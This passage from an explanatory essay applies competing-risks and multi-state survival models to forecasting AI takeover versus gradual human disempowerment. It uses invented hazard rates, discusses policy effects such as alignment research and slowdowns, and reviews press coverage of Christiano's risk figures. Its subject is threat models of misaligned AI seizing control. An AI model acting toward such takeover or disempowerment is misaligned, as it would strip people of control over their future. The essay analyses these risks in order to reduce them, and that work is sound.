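- **Partial dependence:** people have lost much of their influence to AI but could still regain it with years of effort.

The boundary between dependence and lock-in matters most because only lock-in counts as a permanent loss. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate a great deal may still have the right to decide, alternatives to the AI they use, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. However much AI does, the world is dependent rather than locked in as long as these give people a realistic way to reverse the delegation.

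### The four-state example (invented inputs)

The example covers 20 years and starts with people in control. The yearly rates are 0.10 from control to dependence, 0.02 from control directly to takeover, 0.05 from dependence to takeover, and 0.04 from dependence to lock-in, with no recovery from dependence. In any short period, takeover is therefore two and a half times as likely under dependence as under control.

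Futures move from the control state to dependence at a rate of 0.10 per year and directly to takeover at 0.02 per year, for a combined rate of 0.12. After 20 years, exp(−20 × 0.12), or 9%, are still in the control state. Of the 91% that have left, five in six (76% of all futures) became dependent and one in six (15% of all futures) went directly to takeover.

Some of the dependent futures remain dependent at the end. A future that enters dependence in year u is still there in year t with probability exp(−0.09(t − u)), because its combined exit rate is 0.09. Adding this up over all possible entry dates gives

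share in dependence at t = 0.10 × (exp(−0.09t) − exp(−0.12t)) / (0.12 − 0.09),

which is 25% at year 20. The other 51% have entered dependence and left it again. They divide between takeover and lock-in in the ratio 5 to 4, the ratio of the two exit rates.

| Outcome after 20 years | Share of futures |
|---|---|
| Human control | 9% |
| Partial dependence | 25% |
| Takeover directly from control | 15% |
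| Takeover after dependence | 28% |
| Locked-in disempowerment | 23% |

Takeover happens in 43% of futures and locked-in disempowerment in 23%, so people permanently lose control in 66%. If the rates change over time, the year-by-year spreadsheet works here too, with one column per state.

The calculation assumes that each rate depends only on the current state (the *Markov* property). This is doubtful for lock-in, since people who became dependent last month still have most of their old skills. Gorfine and colleagues describe *semi-Markov* models, in which a rate depends on how long the process has been in its current state. If lock-in were impossible for the first five years of dependence and then had a rate of 0.08 (also invented), takeover would happen in 45% of futures and lock-in in 22%, so the simpler assumption has little effect on the results here.

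### Two ways to misread dependence

A forecaster could put the probability of human disempowerment in this example at 76% or 23%, depending on whether partial dependence counts. The 76% is the probability of ever entering dependence. Adding it to the 43% probability of takeover gives 119%, because the sum counts the 28% of futures with both twice. Subtracting that 28% once gives 91%, the share of futures in which humans lose full control through dependence, takeover or both.

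The same error can go unnoticed in real data when the total stays below 100%. Gorfine and colleagues use a trial of 929 colon cancer patients, in which the cancer returned in 468 and 452 died. Since 414 of the deaths followed a relapse, 506 patients (54%) relapsed or died. Adding the two figures counts those 414 patients twice and gives 920, or 99% of the patients.

The other mistake is to count every takeover after dependence as gradual disempowerment, on the grounds that disempowerment caused it. This changes the comparison from 43% for takeover and 23% for disempowerment to 15% and 51%. The total is still 66%, because only the attribution rule has changed. A forecaster can avoid the argument by reporting takeovers with and without prior dependence separately, just as Gorfine and colleagues treat deaths with and without earlier illness as separate end states.

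### How many takeovers does dependence cause?

The 28% of futures in which takeover follows dependence include some where takeover would have happened anyway. To isolate the effect of dependence, the forecaster can lower the takeover rate from dependence to 0.02, the same as the rate from control, and leave the other rates unchanged. Takeover then happens in 29% of futures instead of 43%, so the extra danger of dependence adds about 15 percentage points, roughly half of the 28 points.

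If people never became dependent, the direct takeover rate of 0.02 per year would apply in every future for 20 years, and 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33%, would end in takeover. That is only about 10 points below the original 43%, because the futures that would have locked in now remain open to takeover. The role of dependence in takeover risk can therefore be measured in three ways: takeovers that follow dependence make up 28 of the 43 points, the higher takeover rate under dependence adds 15 points, and the existence of dependence adds 10.

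*Causal invariance and identifiability for interventions in multi-state models* (Knudsen, Rytgaard and Martinussen, 2026) gives two conditions for inferring causes from comparisons like these. First, changing one rate must leave the others unchanged. Second, if the rates come from observed cases, no unmeasured factor may affect both the changed rate and a competing or later rate that stays the same.

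One of their examples is a study of how the timing of insemination treatment affected the chance of pregnancy within 18 months among 1,896 couples who had difficulty conceiving. If doctors had treated couples sooner when they had some unrecorded problem, pregnancies after treatment would have been rarer for reasons unrelated to its timing.

The same difficulty arises for AI because weak government, a possible shared cause of both pathways, could speed up dependence and also make takeover easier. Dependent societies might then suffer more takeovers even if dependence itself did not raise the risk. An expert who gives 0.05 for the rate from dependence should therefore say whether it describes the kind of society that tends to become dependent, or what would happen if a society like ours became dependent. Only the second meaning supports the 15-point estimate.

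### Adding recovery

Jedlička in effect objects that the example lacks an arrow from dependence back to control. Medical models often include arrows back to an earlier state. Gorfine and colleagues, for example, mention chronic lung disease, whose symptoms can develop and then resolve.

Suppose dependent societies return to full control at a rate of 0.10 per year (an invented input), the same rate at which others become dependent. After 20 years, people are in control in 25% of futures instead of 9%, and dependent in 17% instead of 25%. Locked-in disempowerment falls from 23% to 17%, but takeover falls only from 43% to 41%, because recovered societies still face the direct route to takeover and some become dependent again.

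Recovery does not change the 76% chance of becoming dependent at least once, since it happens only after dependence. But with recovery, the forecaster can no longer calculate that chance by adding up the futures that end dependent, locked in or taken over after dependence. Some futures that end in the control state were also dependent earlier, so the forecaster has to count first entries into dependence separately.

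The example also assumes that a society learns nothing from its recovery. A society that had just regained its institutions might be slower to give them up again, which would further reduce both final losses. A partial correction could also help, for example if alarmed governments kept AI in their ministries but removed it from their armies. The forecaster would represent this by lowering the takeover rate from dependence rather than raising the recovery rate. If visible dependence made people so careful that this rate fell below 0.02, dependence would make takeover less likely while it lasted, though lock-in would still be possible.

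### Clifford's result

The extra state also limits what we can learn from data. In 1977 the statistician Peter Clifford studied experiments in which researchers learn an animal's illness only when it dies or when they kill it to examine it. He proved that such data cannot determine the rates at which animals move between illness states or die from them. Yandell (1982), in *Nonidentifiability of lethality in the Survival Experiment with Serial Sacrifice*, shows how badly this can mislead researchers.

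Yandell considers irradiated mice that are 400 days old. About 6.5% of the living mice had an endocrine tumor, and over the next 50 days about 2% of all the mice died with one. If no mouse developed a tumor and died within those 50 days, then 30% of the mice that started with a tumor would have died, compared with 18% of the others. If instead 2% of the mice without tumors developed one and died in that time, they would account for nearly all the deaths with tumors, and the death rate among mice that started with a tumor would be only about 1%. The same data can therefore make the tumors look dangerous or harmless, depending on how many mice are assumed to develop one and die within the 50 days.

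The four-state example has a similar ambiguity. The two sets of rates below produce exactly the same pattern of final losses, with takeovers and lock-ins equally common at every date.

| | Original rates | Alternative rates |
|---|---|---|
| Control to dependence | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Control to takeover | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Dependence to takeover | 0.05 | about 0.063 |
| Dependence to lock-in | 0.04 | about 0.057 |
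| Takeover by year 20 | 43% | 43% |
| Locked-in disempowerment by year 20 | 23% | 23% |
| Still in control at year 20 | 9% | 17% |
| Still dependent at year 20 | 25% | 17% |
| Takeover after dependence | 28% | 25% |

With the alternative rates, fewer societies become dependent, but dependence is more dangerous. Someone who saw a million futures but recorded only when and how each one ended could not tell which set of rates was correct.

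The difference shows up in the futures that have not ended. *Nonidentifiability in model calibration and implications for medical decision making* describes the same remedy for a three-state cancer model. When the researchers fitted the model to survival figures alone, sets of rates that fit equally well gave different benefits for a hypothetical treatment, either 0.67 or 0.31 years of life. Also fitting the model to the ratio between the two living states over time removed the ambiguity.

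Forecasters have no such record for AI, but they can instead ask an expert how likely people are to be partially dependent in 20 years if they have not permanently lost control by then. The original rates imply 73% and the alternative ones 51%. An expert who finds one of these answers absurd tells the forecaster something that the takeover and lock-in probabilities could not. The expert's answer is still a judgment, and it helps only if the expert understands what counts as partial dependence.

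### When the extra states are worth it

The simpler model can be enough for a forecaster who only wants to know which permanent loss comes first. *Multistate Models as a Framework for Estimand Specification in Clinical Trials* (2022) makes a similar point about the illness-death model, that researchers interested only in the first event can ignore what happens after the illness begins. Here the first *permanent* loss can come after dependence, so the forecaster can't ignore what happens after dependence begins, but can combine control and dependence into a single state called "not yet lost".

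The hazards in that state are averages over its controlled and dependent futures. In the example, the takeover hazard rises from 0.02 at the start to 0.042 in year 20, and the lock-in hazard rises from zero to 0.029. Entering these changing hazards into the ordinary race gives the same 43% and 23%. The race gives the wrong probabilities only if the forecaster holds the takeover hazard at 0.02, ignoring that growing dependence raises it.

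Separate states are useful when the forecaster expects to learn which one the world is in. The five-year risk of takeover is 12% starting from control and 20% starting from dependence, while the risk of lock-in is 4% and 16% respectively. Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures that could help distinguish the two states, including how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how large a part they play in courts and security forces. A forecaster who is unsure whether the world is already dependent can average the two sets of results, weighting each by the probability of its starting state.

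The extra states also help to assess a policy that affects one transition, such as keeping AI out of the army in a society that already depends on AI. They add little over short periods, because few futures have time to pass through two stages. In the first three years of the example, takeover happens in 7% of all futures, and it follows dependence on AI in less than 2% of all futures.

The drawback is that the forecaster has to estimate four rates, or five with recovery, instead of two hazards. The forecaster also has little earlier work to draw on. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* presents what it calls a proof-of-concept model of whether oversight can keep up with AI. Its authors knew of no earlier quantitative treatment of that question.

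The rate from dependence to takeover needs the most justification. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.10, with the other rates unchanged, increases the 20-year probability of takeover from 29% to 59%. A forecaster who has reasons for a particular value, or at least for a range narrower than 0.02 to 0.10, should keep dependence as a separate state. Otherwise, it is better to use the two-pathway race and try several rising takeover hazards.

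## What reducing one risk does to the other

A policy that prevents takeovers gives gradual disempowerment more time to happen. To estimate how much the policy helps, a forecaster has to recalculate the probabilities of both pathways and their total.

### Halving the takeover hazard (invented inputs)

Suppose a policy halves the takeover hazard in every year of the main example and leaves the disempowerment hazard unchanged. Over 30 years, the probability that takeover comes first falls from 43% to 25%, while the probability that disempowerment comes first rises from 30% to 39%. The probability that either happens falls from 73% to 63% (the parts add up to 64% because of rounding).

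| Years | Disempowerment hazard per year | In control at the start: before | In control at the start: after | Disempowerment first: before | Disempowerment first: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.005 | 100% | 100% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| 5–15 | 0.02 | 72.3% | 83.9% | 11.9% | 14.5% |
| 15–30 | 0.03 | 48.4% | 62.2% | 16.4% | 21.8% |
| Total | | | | 30.4% | 38.6% |

Disempowerment becomes more common because more futures last long enough to reach it, although its hazard is the same as before in every row. Takeover falls by 18 percentage points, while disempowerment rises by eight and the share of futures in which people still have control at year 30 rises by ten. Counting only takeovers would therefore make the policy's benefit look nearly twice as large as it is.

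With takeover risk removed entirely, the total risk equals the net probability of disempowerment, which is 49% if the pathways are independent. Eliminating a 43% risk of takeover therefore lowers the total by only 24 percentage points. Removing the first half of the takeover hazard lowers the total by ten points, and removing the second half lowers it by another 14, because a future that avoids one takeover is less likely to end in a later one when little takeover hazard remains.

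If nobody knows how the pathways are linked, Peterson's bounds put the gain from removing takeover between 0 and 43 points. The gain would be zero if every future saved from takeover ended in disempowerment by year 30, and 43 points if none did. Assuming that Slud and Rubinstein's ratio lies between one half and two narrows the range to between 14 and 32 points.

A hidden shared cause also complicates partial reductions. In the earlier example of fragile and robust worlds, halving the takeover hazard in both kinds lowers the 20-year probability of takeover from 36% to 22% and raises that of disempowerment from 18% to 22%. The average disempowerment hazard in year 20 also rises, from just under 0.010 to 0.012, even though it is unchanged in every individual world, because most of the worlds the policy saves are fragile ones. The forecaster should therefore again calculate each kind of world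 separately before averaging.

### The subdistribution hazard

Medical researchers often use a second kind of hazard, the *subdistribution hazard*, which does change when a competing risk falls. For disempowerment, it is the rate of disempowerment among all futures that have not already ended in disempowerment, including those that have ended in takeover.

Out of 1,000 futures in the main example, people still have control in about 484 at year 15, and about 375 have ended in takeover. The cause-specific hazard of disempowerment is 0.03 and applies only to the 484 futures in which it can still happen, so disempowerment occurs at a rate of about 14.5 futures per year. The subdistribution hazard divides that rate by all 860 or so futures that have not ended in disempowerment, including those that ended in takeover, which gives about 0.017.

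When the policy halves the takeover hazard, people still have control in 622 futures at year 15, and 210 have ended in takeover. The cause-specific hazard of disempowerment is still 0.03, but its subdistribution hazard rises to 0.022. In general,

subdistribution hazard = cause-specific hazard × S(t)/(1 − F(t)),

where S is the survival probability and F is the cumulative incidence of disempowerment. Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020), in *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, call the fraction the *reduction factor*. It is the share of the futures in the larger group that can still end in disempowerment, and the policy raises it from 56% to 75% at year 15.

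The cumulative incidence can be calculated from the subdistribution hazard alone, without the hazards of the other pathways. If Λ is the subdistribution hazard added up over time, the cumulative incidence is F = 1 − exp(−Λ). Fine and Gray built a model on this relationship in *A Proportional Hazards Model for the Subdistribution of a Competing Risk* (1999). The Fine–Gray model assumes that a characteristic such as age or treatment multiplies the subdistribution hazard by the same factor at all times, so a factor above 1 always means a higher cumulative incidence.

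A cause-specific hazard comes with no such guarantee. Doubling both hazards in the main example raises takeover from 43% to 63% but leaves disempowerment at 30%, because earlier takeovers prevent the additional disempowerment that its higher hazard would have caused. *Pretransplant survival of patients with end-stage heart failure under competing risks* found a similar pattern among people waiting for heart transplants. Patients with one priority status had a cause-specific hazard of death 54% lower than the comparison group's, but their subdistribution hazard was 5% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were much less likely to receive a transplant or an implant, so they had more time to die while waiting.

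### Which hazard to use

Austin and colleagues' 2016 introduction gives the usual advice, which is to use cause-specific hazards to study causes and subdistribution hazards to predict a patient's outcome. For AI, the cause-specific hazard shows whether a policy raises the risk of disempowerment for people who still have control. The subdistribution hazard reflects how likely they are to lose control through disempowerment.

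Researchers who confuse cause-specific and Fine–Gray analyses can draw badly wrong conclusions. In a post for Statistical Horizons, Paul Allison simulated 10,000 cases with two competing events, A and B. Of two correlated characteristics, the first affected only A and the second only B. The cause-specific analysis correctly found that the second characteristic had almost no effect on A. The Fine–Gray analysis found a large, highly significant protective effect, because anything that makes B happen sooner leaves fewer cases in which A can happen. By the same logic, careless AI development that raised only the takeover hazard would seem, in a Fine–Gray analysis, to protect people from gradual disempowerment.

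Allison then added a hidden risk factor that affected both events. Both methods now produced biased estimates, and the Fine–Gray estimates were mostly worse. He acknowledges that Fine and Gray never claimed to estimate causal effects, and he accepts that their model may be useful for prediction, which is its purpose.

Many statisticians also object to counting cases that have already failed as still at risk, and even Fine and Gray called this "unnatural". Putter and colleagues reply that it is a calculation device, and show that researchers can often get exactly the same estimates using only the cases truly at risk, if they adjust for the reduction factor.

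The reply settles whether the calculation is valid, but the subdistribution hazard is still easy to misuse. In the main example, the subdistribution hazard of disempowerment falls from 0.017 in year 15 to 0.011 in year 30, although the danger to people who still have control is constant. If those people ask in year 15 how likely they are to lose control through disempowerment in the next 15 years, the correct answer is 34%. Adding up the original subdistribution hazard would give 19%, because it still allows for takeovers before year 15, which they now know did not happen. Putter and colleagues point out that researchers would have to recalculate the subdistribution hazard for every new starting date, but could keep using the same cause-specific hazards.

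The Fine–Gray assumption of a constant factor also fails in the halving example. The policy multiplies disempowerment's subdistribution hazard by 1.0 at the start, 1.16 in year 5, 1.33 in year 15 and 1.57 in year 30. A single factor of 1.34 would give the correct probability for year 30, but it would give 2.9% for year 5 instead of 2.3%. The choice of method matters most when the competing event is common. In simulations reported in *Competing Risk Analysis in Cardiovascular Outcome Trials* (2026), cause-specific and Fine–Gray estimates of a treatment's effect moved further apart as competing events became more frequent.

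### Probabilities that add up to more than one

Researchers studying two competing events sometimes fit a separate Fine–Gray model for each. Austin, Steyerberg and Putter (2021), in *Fine-Gray subdistribution hazard models to simultaneously estimate the absolute risk*, did this for 9,479 people admitted to Ontario hospitals with a heart attack. Within five years, 24.1% had died of cardiovascular causes and 11.8% of other causes. The researchers used 33 characteristics, such as age and blood pressure, to predict each patient's probability of each kind of death. For 464 patients (4.9%), the two probabilities added up to more than 100%. When the researchers combined two cause-specific models instead, no patient's total exceeded 100%.

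The patients with impossible totals were mostly at high risk of both kinds of death. Their average age was 85, compared with 67 for the rest. The total can also exceed 100% in the main example. If a forecaster starts from 43% and 30% and doubles each subdistribution hazard to represent an especially careless world, the probabilities become 67% and 52%, a total of 119%. Doubling the cause-specific hazards instead gives a total of 93%.

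Austin and colleagues also prove that the problem would remain even with better data. If a characteristic affects both subdistribution hazards and can take any value, then at some values the predicted probabilities of the two events add up to more than 100%. In one of their illustrations, each event has a 45% probability for an average person, and the same characteristic moderately raises both risks. The sum exceeds 100% for 38% of the population.

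*Why you should avoid using multiple Fine–Gray models* (Bonneville, de Wreede and Putter, 2024) explains this by noting that the probability of one event limits the probability of the other. If takeover has a 70% probability of coming first in some kind of world, disempowerment can have at most 30%. A correct Fine–Gray model for takeover therefore restricts which models for disempowerment can be correct, but researchers who fit the two separately ignore this restriction. Both models can be correct only over a limited period and a limited range of characteristics, and even then the separate estimates can add up to more than 100% by chance. Bonneville and colleagues recommend modeling the cause-specific hazards of all the events instead.

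The practical damage is often small. In *Statistical modelling of competing risks with incomplete data*, a thesis that includes the article, Bonneville (2025) mentions several comparisons in which the two approaches predicted about equally well, and expects smaller differences in short studies. A single Fine–Gray model can still be reasonable for researchers who care about only one event, but comparing takeover with disempowerment requires modelling both.

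If a forecaster asks one expert how much a weak government multiplies the probability of takeover, and another how much it multiplies the probability of disempowerment, the two resulting probabilities can add up to more than 100%. This can't happen if the experts instead give multipliers for the cause-specific hazards, meaning the rate at which each outcome occurs while neither has happened yet, and the forecaster calculates both probabilities from those hazards.

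### Three kinds of policy

In the simplest case, alignment research lowers only the takeover hazard. Institutional reform might lower only the disempowerment hazard. For example, Kulveit and colleagues observe that employing people involves minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while using AI systems involves few equivalent costs. A government that narrowed this gap would give firms less reason to replace people. Slower AI development could affect both hazards.

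The table shows the results of applying these policies to the main example over 30 years. All the inputs are invented. The last column gives the average number of years, out of 30, that people keep control.

| Policy | Takeover first | Disempowerment first | Total | Years of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 30% | 73% | 15.7 |
| Takeover hazard halved | 25% | 39% | 63% | 19.1 |
| Disempowerment hazard halved | 45% | 18% | 63% | 17.4 |
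| Both hazards halved | 26% | 22% | 48% | 21.3 |
| Both pathways at half speed | 38% | 14% | 52% | 20.4 |
| Only takeover at half speed | 34% | 35% | 69% | 17.7 |

Halving either hazard lowers the total by about the same amount, even though takeover comes first much more often. The total depends on the two cumulative hazards, which are almost equal at year 30 (0.65 and 0.675). If the only goal were to keep control until year 30, a funder who ranked the policies by which pathway comes first would therefore overrate alignment research. But because most takeovers come early, halving the takeover hazard gives people another 3.4 years of control on average, twice as much as halving the disempowerment hazard.

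The two policies would also lower the total by more together than the sum of their separate effects. One alone would lower it by 10 points and the other by 11, but both would lower it by 25, because a future that avoids one pathway would then be less likely to end in the other.

In the half-speed rows, each year of the original example takes two years. If this applies to both pathways, people reach year 30 with the risks they would otherwise have faced by year 15. Slowing only the takeover pathway helps much less. That pathway could slow on its own if governments restricted research on the most capable systems while companies kept adopting existing ones at the usual pace.

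Slowing both pathways to half speed would, by itself, only postpone the losses. The total would still reach 73%, but after 60 years instead of 30. If people also used the extra time for safety research that halved the takeover hazard at every stage, the total at year 30 would be 38% instead of 52%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the objection that slower AI development could also slow alignment research, because researchers may need advanced AI systems both to study and to help with the work. They reply, in part, that many safety methods are useful only if developers can stop. A test that shows a system to be dangerous does little good if competition forces its developer to release it anyway. This is a reason to estimate the combined effect of alignment research and a slowdown instead of each effect alone, though it doesn't show how large the combined effect would be.

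### Would alignment be enough?

Kulveit and colleagues write that methods of aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient" to stop gradual disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim that solving alignment and applying the solution to every leading system would by itself eliminate only one of their five catastrophic risks, takeover by misaligned AI, though aligned AI might help with the others.

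In the main example, 49% of futures still end in disempowerment when takeover is impossible. This is consistent with their claim but doesn't test it, because the example assumes that alignment leaves the disempowerment hazard unchanged. The argument for that assumption is that firms would still face competitive pressure to replace people even if AI were aligned.

Critics who expect people to keep their power with the help of obedient AI advisers in effect reject the assumption. If they are right, alignment would lower both hazards. If it eliminated the takeover hazard and halved the disempowerment hazard, the remaining risk would be 29%. Cutting the disempowerment hazard by three quarters instead would leave 16%, and getting below 10% would require cutting it by about 84%. This requirement is demanding only because the example starts with a high disempowerment hazard. If that hazard started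 a tenth as large, the remaining risk would be less than 7% even if alignment removed only the takeover hazard.

The claim that alignment alone leaves the slower risk in place is therefore logically sound, because AI that obeys its owners does not by itself stop them from handing over control. How worrying this is depends on the disempowerment hazard and how much aligned AI would reduce it. Neither paper estimates either quantity.

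Alignment also may not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the first very capable systems might be safe while later, more powerful ones are misaligned. If alignment removed the takeover hazard for the first five years of the main example and then stopped working, the 30-year total would be 64% instead of 49%.

Power seizure by people is a third risk. With the invented hazard of 0.01 per year used earlier for power seizures, the three risks have a total probability of 80%. Removing takeover lowers the total to 62%, while the probability of a power seizure rises from 14% to 21% because there is more time for one to happen. If obedient AI also made seizures easier and doubled their hazard, the total would be 72%, so alignment would lower it by 8 percentage points instead of 18.

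### How the takeover is prevented

The risk of disempowerment "if takeover were prevented" depends on how takeover is prevented. One reader of Allison's post on Statistical Horizons pointed out that using a net probability means assuming that whatever removed the other risks did not directly affect the one that remains. Real interventions seldom meet that assumption. The table compares three interventions that remove the risk of takeover completely, again with invented inputs.

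| How takeover becomes impossible | Effect on the disempowerment hazard | Disempowerment within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| People trust well-aligned AI and delegate more to it | Rises by half | 64% |
| Security measures stop seizures and change nothing else | None | 49% |
| A worldwide ban keeps AI less capable | Falls by half | 29% |

The ban lowers the total by 45 points, more than the apparent maximum of 43. Peterson's bounds allow for any link between the pathways but assume that disempowerment would still happen in every future where it came first. A ban could also prevent some of those losses. An intervention's effect could also fall below the lower bound of zero. If preventing takeovers led people to delegate so much that the disempowerment hazard doubled, the total would be slightly higher than with no intervention.

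To keep track of these effects, we can split a policy into a part that affects only takeover and a part that affects only disempowerment. Suppose alignment research halves the takeover hazard, and greater trust in AI raises the disempowerment hazard by a fifth (another invented input). The probability that disempowerment comes first then rises from 30% to 44%, or about 13 points before rounding. About eight of those points come from the additional futures in which people avoid takeover, and the other five come from the higher disempowerment hazard. Governments could reduce those five points by limiting what people delegate to AI, even to AI they trust.

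The split is less useful when no real policy could produce one part without the other. A ban on more capable AI works against both pathways by the same means, so it couldn't affect takeover without also affecting disempowerment. For such a policy, the forecaster can estimate both hazards with it in place and recalculate the whole example.

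## Reporting and checking the forecast

A forecaster has to report the forecast so that other people can use and check it. In the main example, takeover comes first within 30 years in 43 out of 100 possible futures, gradual disempowerment comes first in 30, and people still have control after 30 years in the other 27.

### A reporting template

The main example has only two pathways, so the rows for the other two outcomes contain zeros. A report should print those zeros because they show readers what the forecaster left out. The last column includes these outcomes, using invented hazards of 0.01 per year for power seizure by people (the same as earlier) and 0.005 per year for other permanent catastrophes (new here).

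| First permanent loss within 30 years | Main example, out of 100 futures | All four pathways, out of 100 futures |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 43 | 39 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 30 | 24 |
| Power seizure by people | 0 (assumed) | 13 |
| Other permanent catastrophe | 0 (assumed) | 7 |
| None | 27 | 17 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Readers also need to know what the numbers assume. For the main example, the notes under the table would be:

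- Horizon: 30 years from a stated date, such as January 1, 2027.
- Conditions: none. The figures cover both fast and slow AI development.
- Attribution rule: the first irreversible step, with gradual disempowerment dated by lock-in. A takeover that follows partial dependence counts as a takeover.
- Links between the pathways: the hazards already determine these figures, so they need no further assumption.
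- Inputs: the hazards for each year and the name of whoever judged them. Here they are invented.

A stacked chart adds the timing. The horizontal axis runs from year 0 to year 30, and the vertical axis runs from 0 to 100 futures. The bottom band shows takeover, which covers 26 futures in year 5, 38 in year 15 and 43 in year 30. The band above it shows gradual disempowerment, which covers 2, 14 and 30 futures in the same years. The white space at the top represents the futures in which people still have control. The top edge of the second band reaches 73 in year 30, which a hurried reader could mistake for the probability of gradual disempowerment, so it helps to print "30" inside the band.

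Net probabilities belong in a separate table, under a title such as "Hypothetical worlds: do not add".

| Hypothetical world | Event within 30 years | If the pathways are independent | Whatever the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment cannot happen | Takeover | 48% | 43–73% |
| Takeover cannot happen | Gradual disempowerment | 49% | 30–73% |

### Ranges for linked probabilities

The hazards are judgments, so a report should show how much the results depend on them. Giving each outcome its own range is risky because readers may combine endpoints that can't occur together. The outcomes share the same 100 futures, so if takeover is at the top of its range, fewer are left for the other outcomes.

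To solve this, the forecaster draws the hazards for both pathways in every year as one set and calculates all the outcomes from that set. The forecaster repeats this a few thousand times and summarizes the results. Three draws, made by multiplying the hazards of the main example by invented factors, are enough to illustrate the method.

| Draw | Takeover hazard | Disempowerment hazard | Takeover first | Disempowerment first | Neither |
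|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doubled | Unchanged | 67% | 19% | 14% |
| 2 | Halved | Doubled | 22% | 59% | 19% |
| 3 | Halved | Halved | 26% | 22% | 52% |
| Average | | | 38% | 33% | 28% |
| Lowest to highest | | | 22–67% | 19–59% | 14–52% |

Each draw adds up to 100%, and so do the averages before rounding. But the midpoints of the three ranges add up to about 116%, and the medians to 67%. Torges's method of adding midpoints could also give a wrong total.

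The probability of losing control at all is 86%, 81% and 48% in the three draws, a range of 48–86%. Adding the ends of the two separate ranges would instead give 41–126%. Comparing the probabilities within each draw also shows that takeover is more likely than disempowerment to come first in two of the three, though only slightly in draw 3.

The draws have to reflect any shared causes. If fast AI progress raises both hazards, a high takeover hazard should usually come with a high disempowerment hazard. Drawing the two separately would produce too few sets where both are high or both are low, and the range for the total would be too narrow. Drawing each year separately also makes the range too narrow, because high and low years cancel out.

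If the three draws are equally likely, the 38% average is the forecaster's probability that takeover comes first. The range around it shows how far that probability could move if the forecaster learned which hazards were right.

### How readers understand the numbers

The best-known experiment comparing counts with percentages is reported in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), by the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage. They gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 problems, such as working out how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. The students reasoned correctly 16% of the time when the problems used percentages and 46% of the time when they used *natural frequencies*, which are counts from a single group (10 of 1,000 women have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive).

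This should help most with conditional forecasts. In the earlier example with invented weights, AI development continues at full speed in 60 of 100 futures. Takeover happens in 30 of those and in 8 of the 40 slower futures. Most readers can add these to get 38 out of 100, but fewer would work out that total from percentages such as "50% given full speed".

Stating a risk as a count can also make it more alarming than stating it as a percentage. In a study published in 2000, Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked forensic clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. When the clinicians read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused, compared with 21% when they read that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so. A report that gives both forms, as in "43 out of 100 futures (43%)", at least avoids choosing the more frightening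 or the more soothing one.

Readers also need to know what the percentage refers to. For a study published in 2005, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. New York was the only city where most chose the standard meaning, that it rains on three in ten days like tomorrow. Others thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. Readers could similarly take "a 30% chance of disempowerment" to mean that 30% of people will lose their influence, or that everyone will lose 30% of it.

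Charts with several outcomes can be hard to read. Brian Zikmund-Fisher, Angela Fagerlin and Peter Ubel (2008) tested graphics from a breast cancer decision tool on 1,619 women. The standard version had a bar for each of four treatments, divided to show how many patients were alive, had died of cancer or had died of something else. When asked how much chemotherapy would add to hormone therapy, 51% of the women who saw this version answered correctly, compared with 77% of those who saw a grid of small figures for only the two relevant treatments. The grid version changed both the chart format and the number of treatments shown, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

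None of these experiments tested whether readers can tell a cumulative incidence from a net probability. Medical researchers often confuse the two, so it seems unlikely that the public does better.

### What the press did with Christiano's figures

Christiano's remarks of November 2026 show how a forecast can change when other people repeat it. In his lecture, the coin flip had a three-year horizon and was conditional on the fastest possible development. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) kept both the horizon and a condition in its headline. But its condition, that labs "fail to take proactive steps", is looser, because a lab could take some steps and still develop AI much too fast. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) kept the three years but gave no probability.

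Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*, reported the coin flip correctly in the text but then called it a risk of "total annihilation", which Christiano's definition of takeover doesn't require. Four days later, Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, moved the coin flip to "the next year or so". Assuming a constant hazard, shortening the period for a 50% risk from three years to one triples the hazard, from 0.23 to 0.69 per year.

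Wilkins's headline was based on a forecast by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, but Wilkins attributed it to Christiano. Dellinger's article, which Wilkins cited, had quoted Shlegeris as putting "maybe 20%" on AI misalignment disrupting people's normal lives within a year because they were dead, enslaved or affected by the wider damage. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал made the same misattribution the next day in *Член ради директорів OpenAI каже, що вже за рік ми можемо опинитися* (2026). The event Shlegeris forecast is also much broader than takeover, because it includes wars and released bioweapons from which humanity could recover.

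Christiano's most widely repeated sentence was that for most people in the room, the most likely cause of death was an AI accident. Gibbs (2026) replaced the people in the room with "you" in the headline *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. Wells went further with the subtitle "AI will probably kill most of us".

The original sentence is a claim about competing risks. It ranks causes of death by cumulative incidence, and the top cause can account for well under 50% of deaths. If, to use invented figures, AI caused 30% of the deaths in that room, heart disease 20%, cancer 17%, and many smaller causes the rest, AI would be the most likely cause of death even though 70% of the people would die of something else.

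The one-year figure changed in less obvious ways. Christiano told Patel that the risk was more like 10% than 1%, a rough comparison that might also fit 6% or 15%. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turned this into a point estimate, though the text quoted his exact words and included the higher risk at full speed. The title of Patel's interview refers to AI that could overthrow the government within 12 months. Christiano put the probability of AI having that ability at about one in three without a slowdown, which is easy to mistake for the probability that AI will use it.

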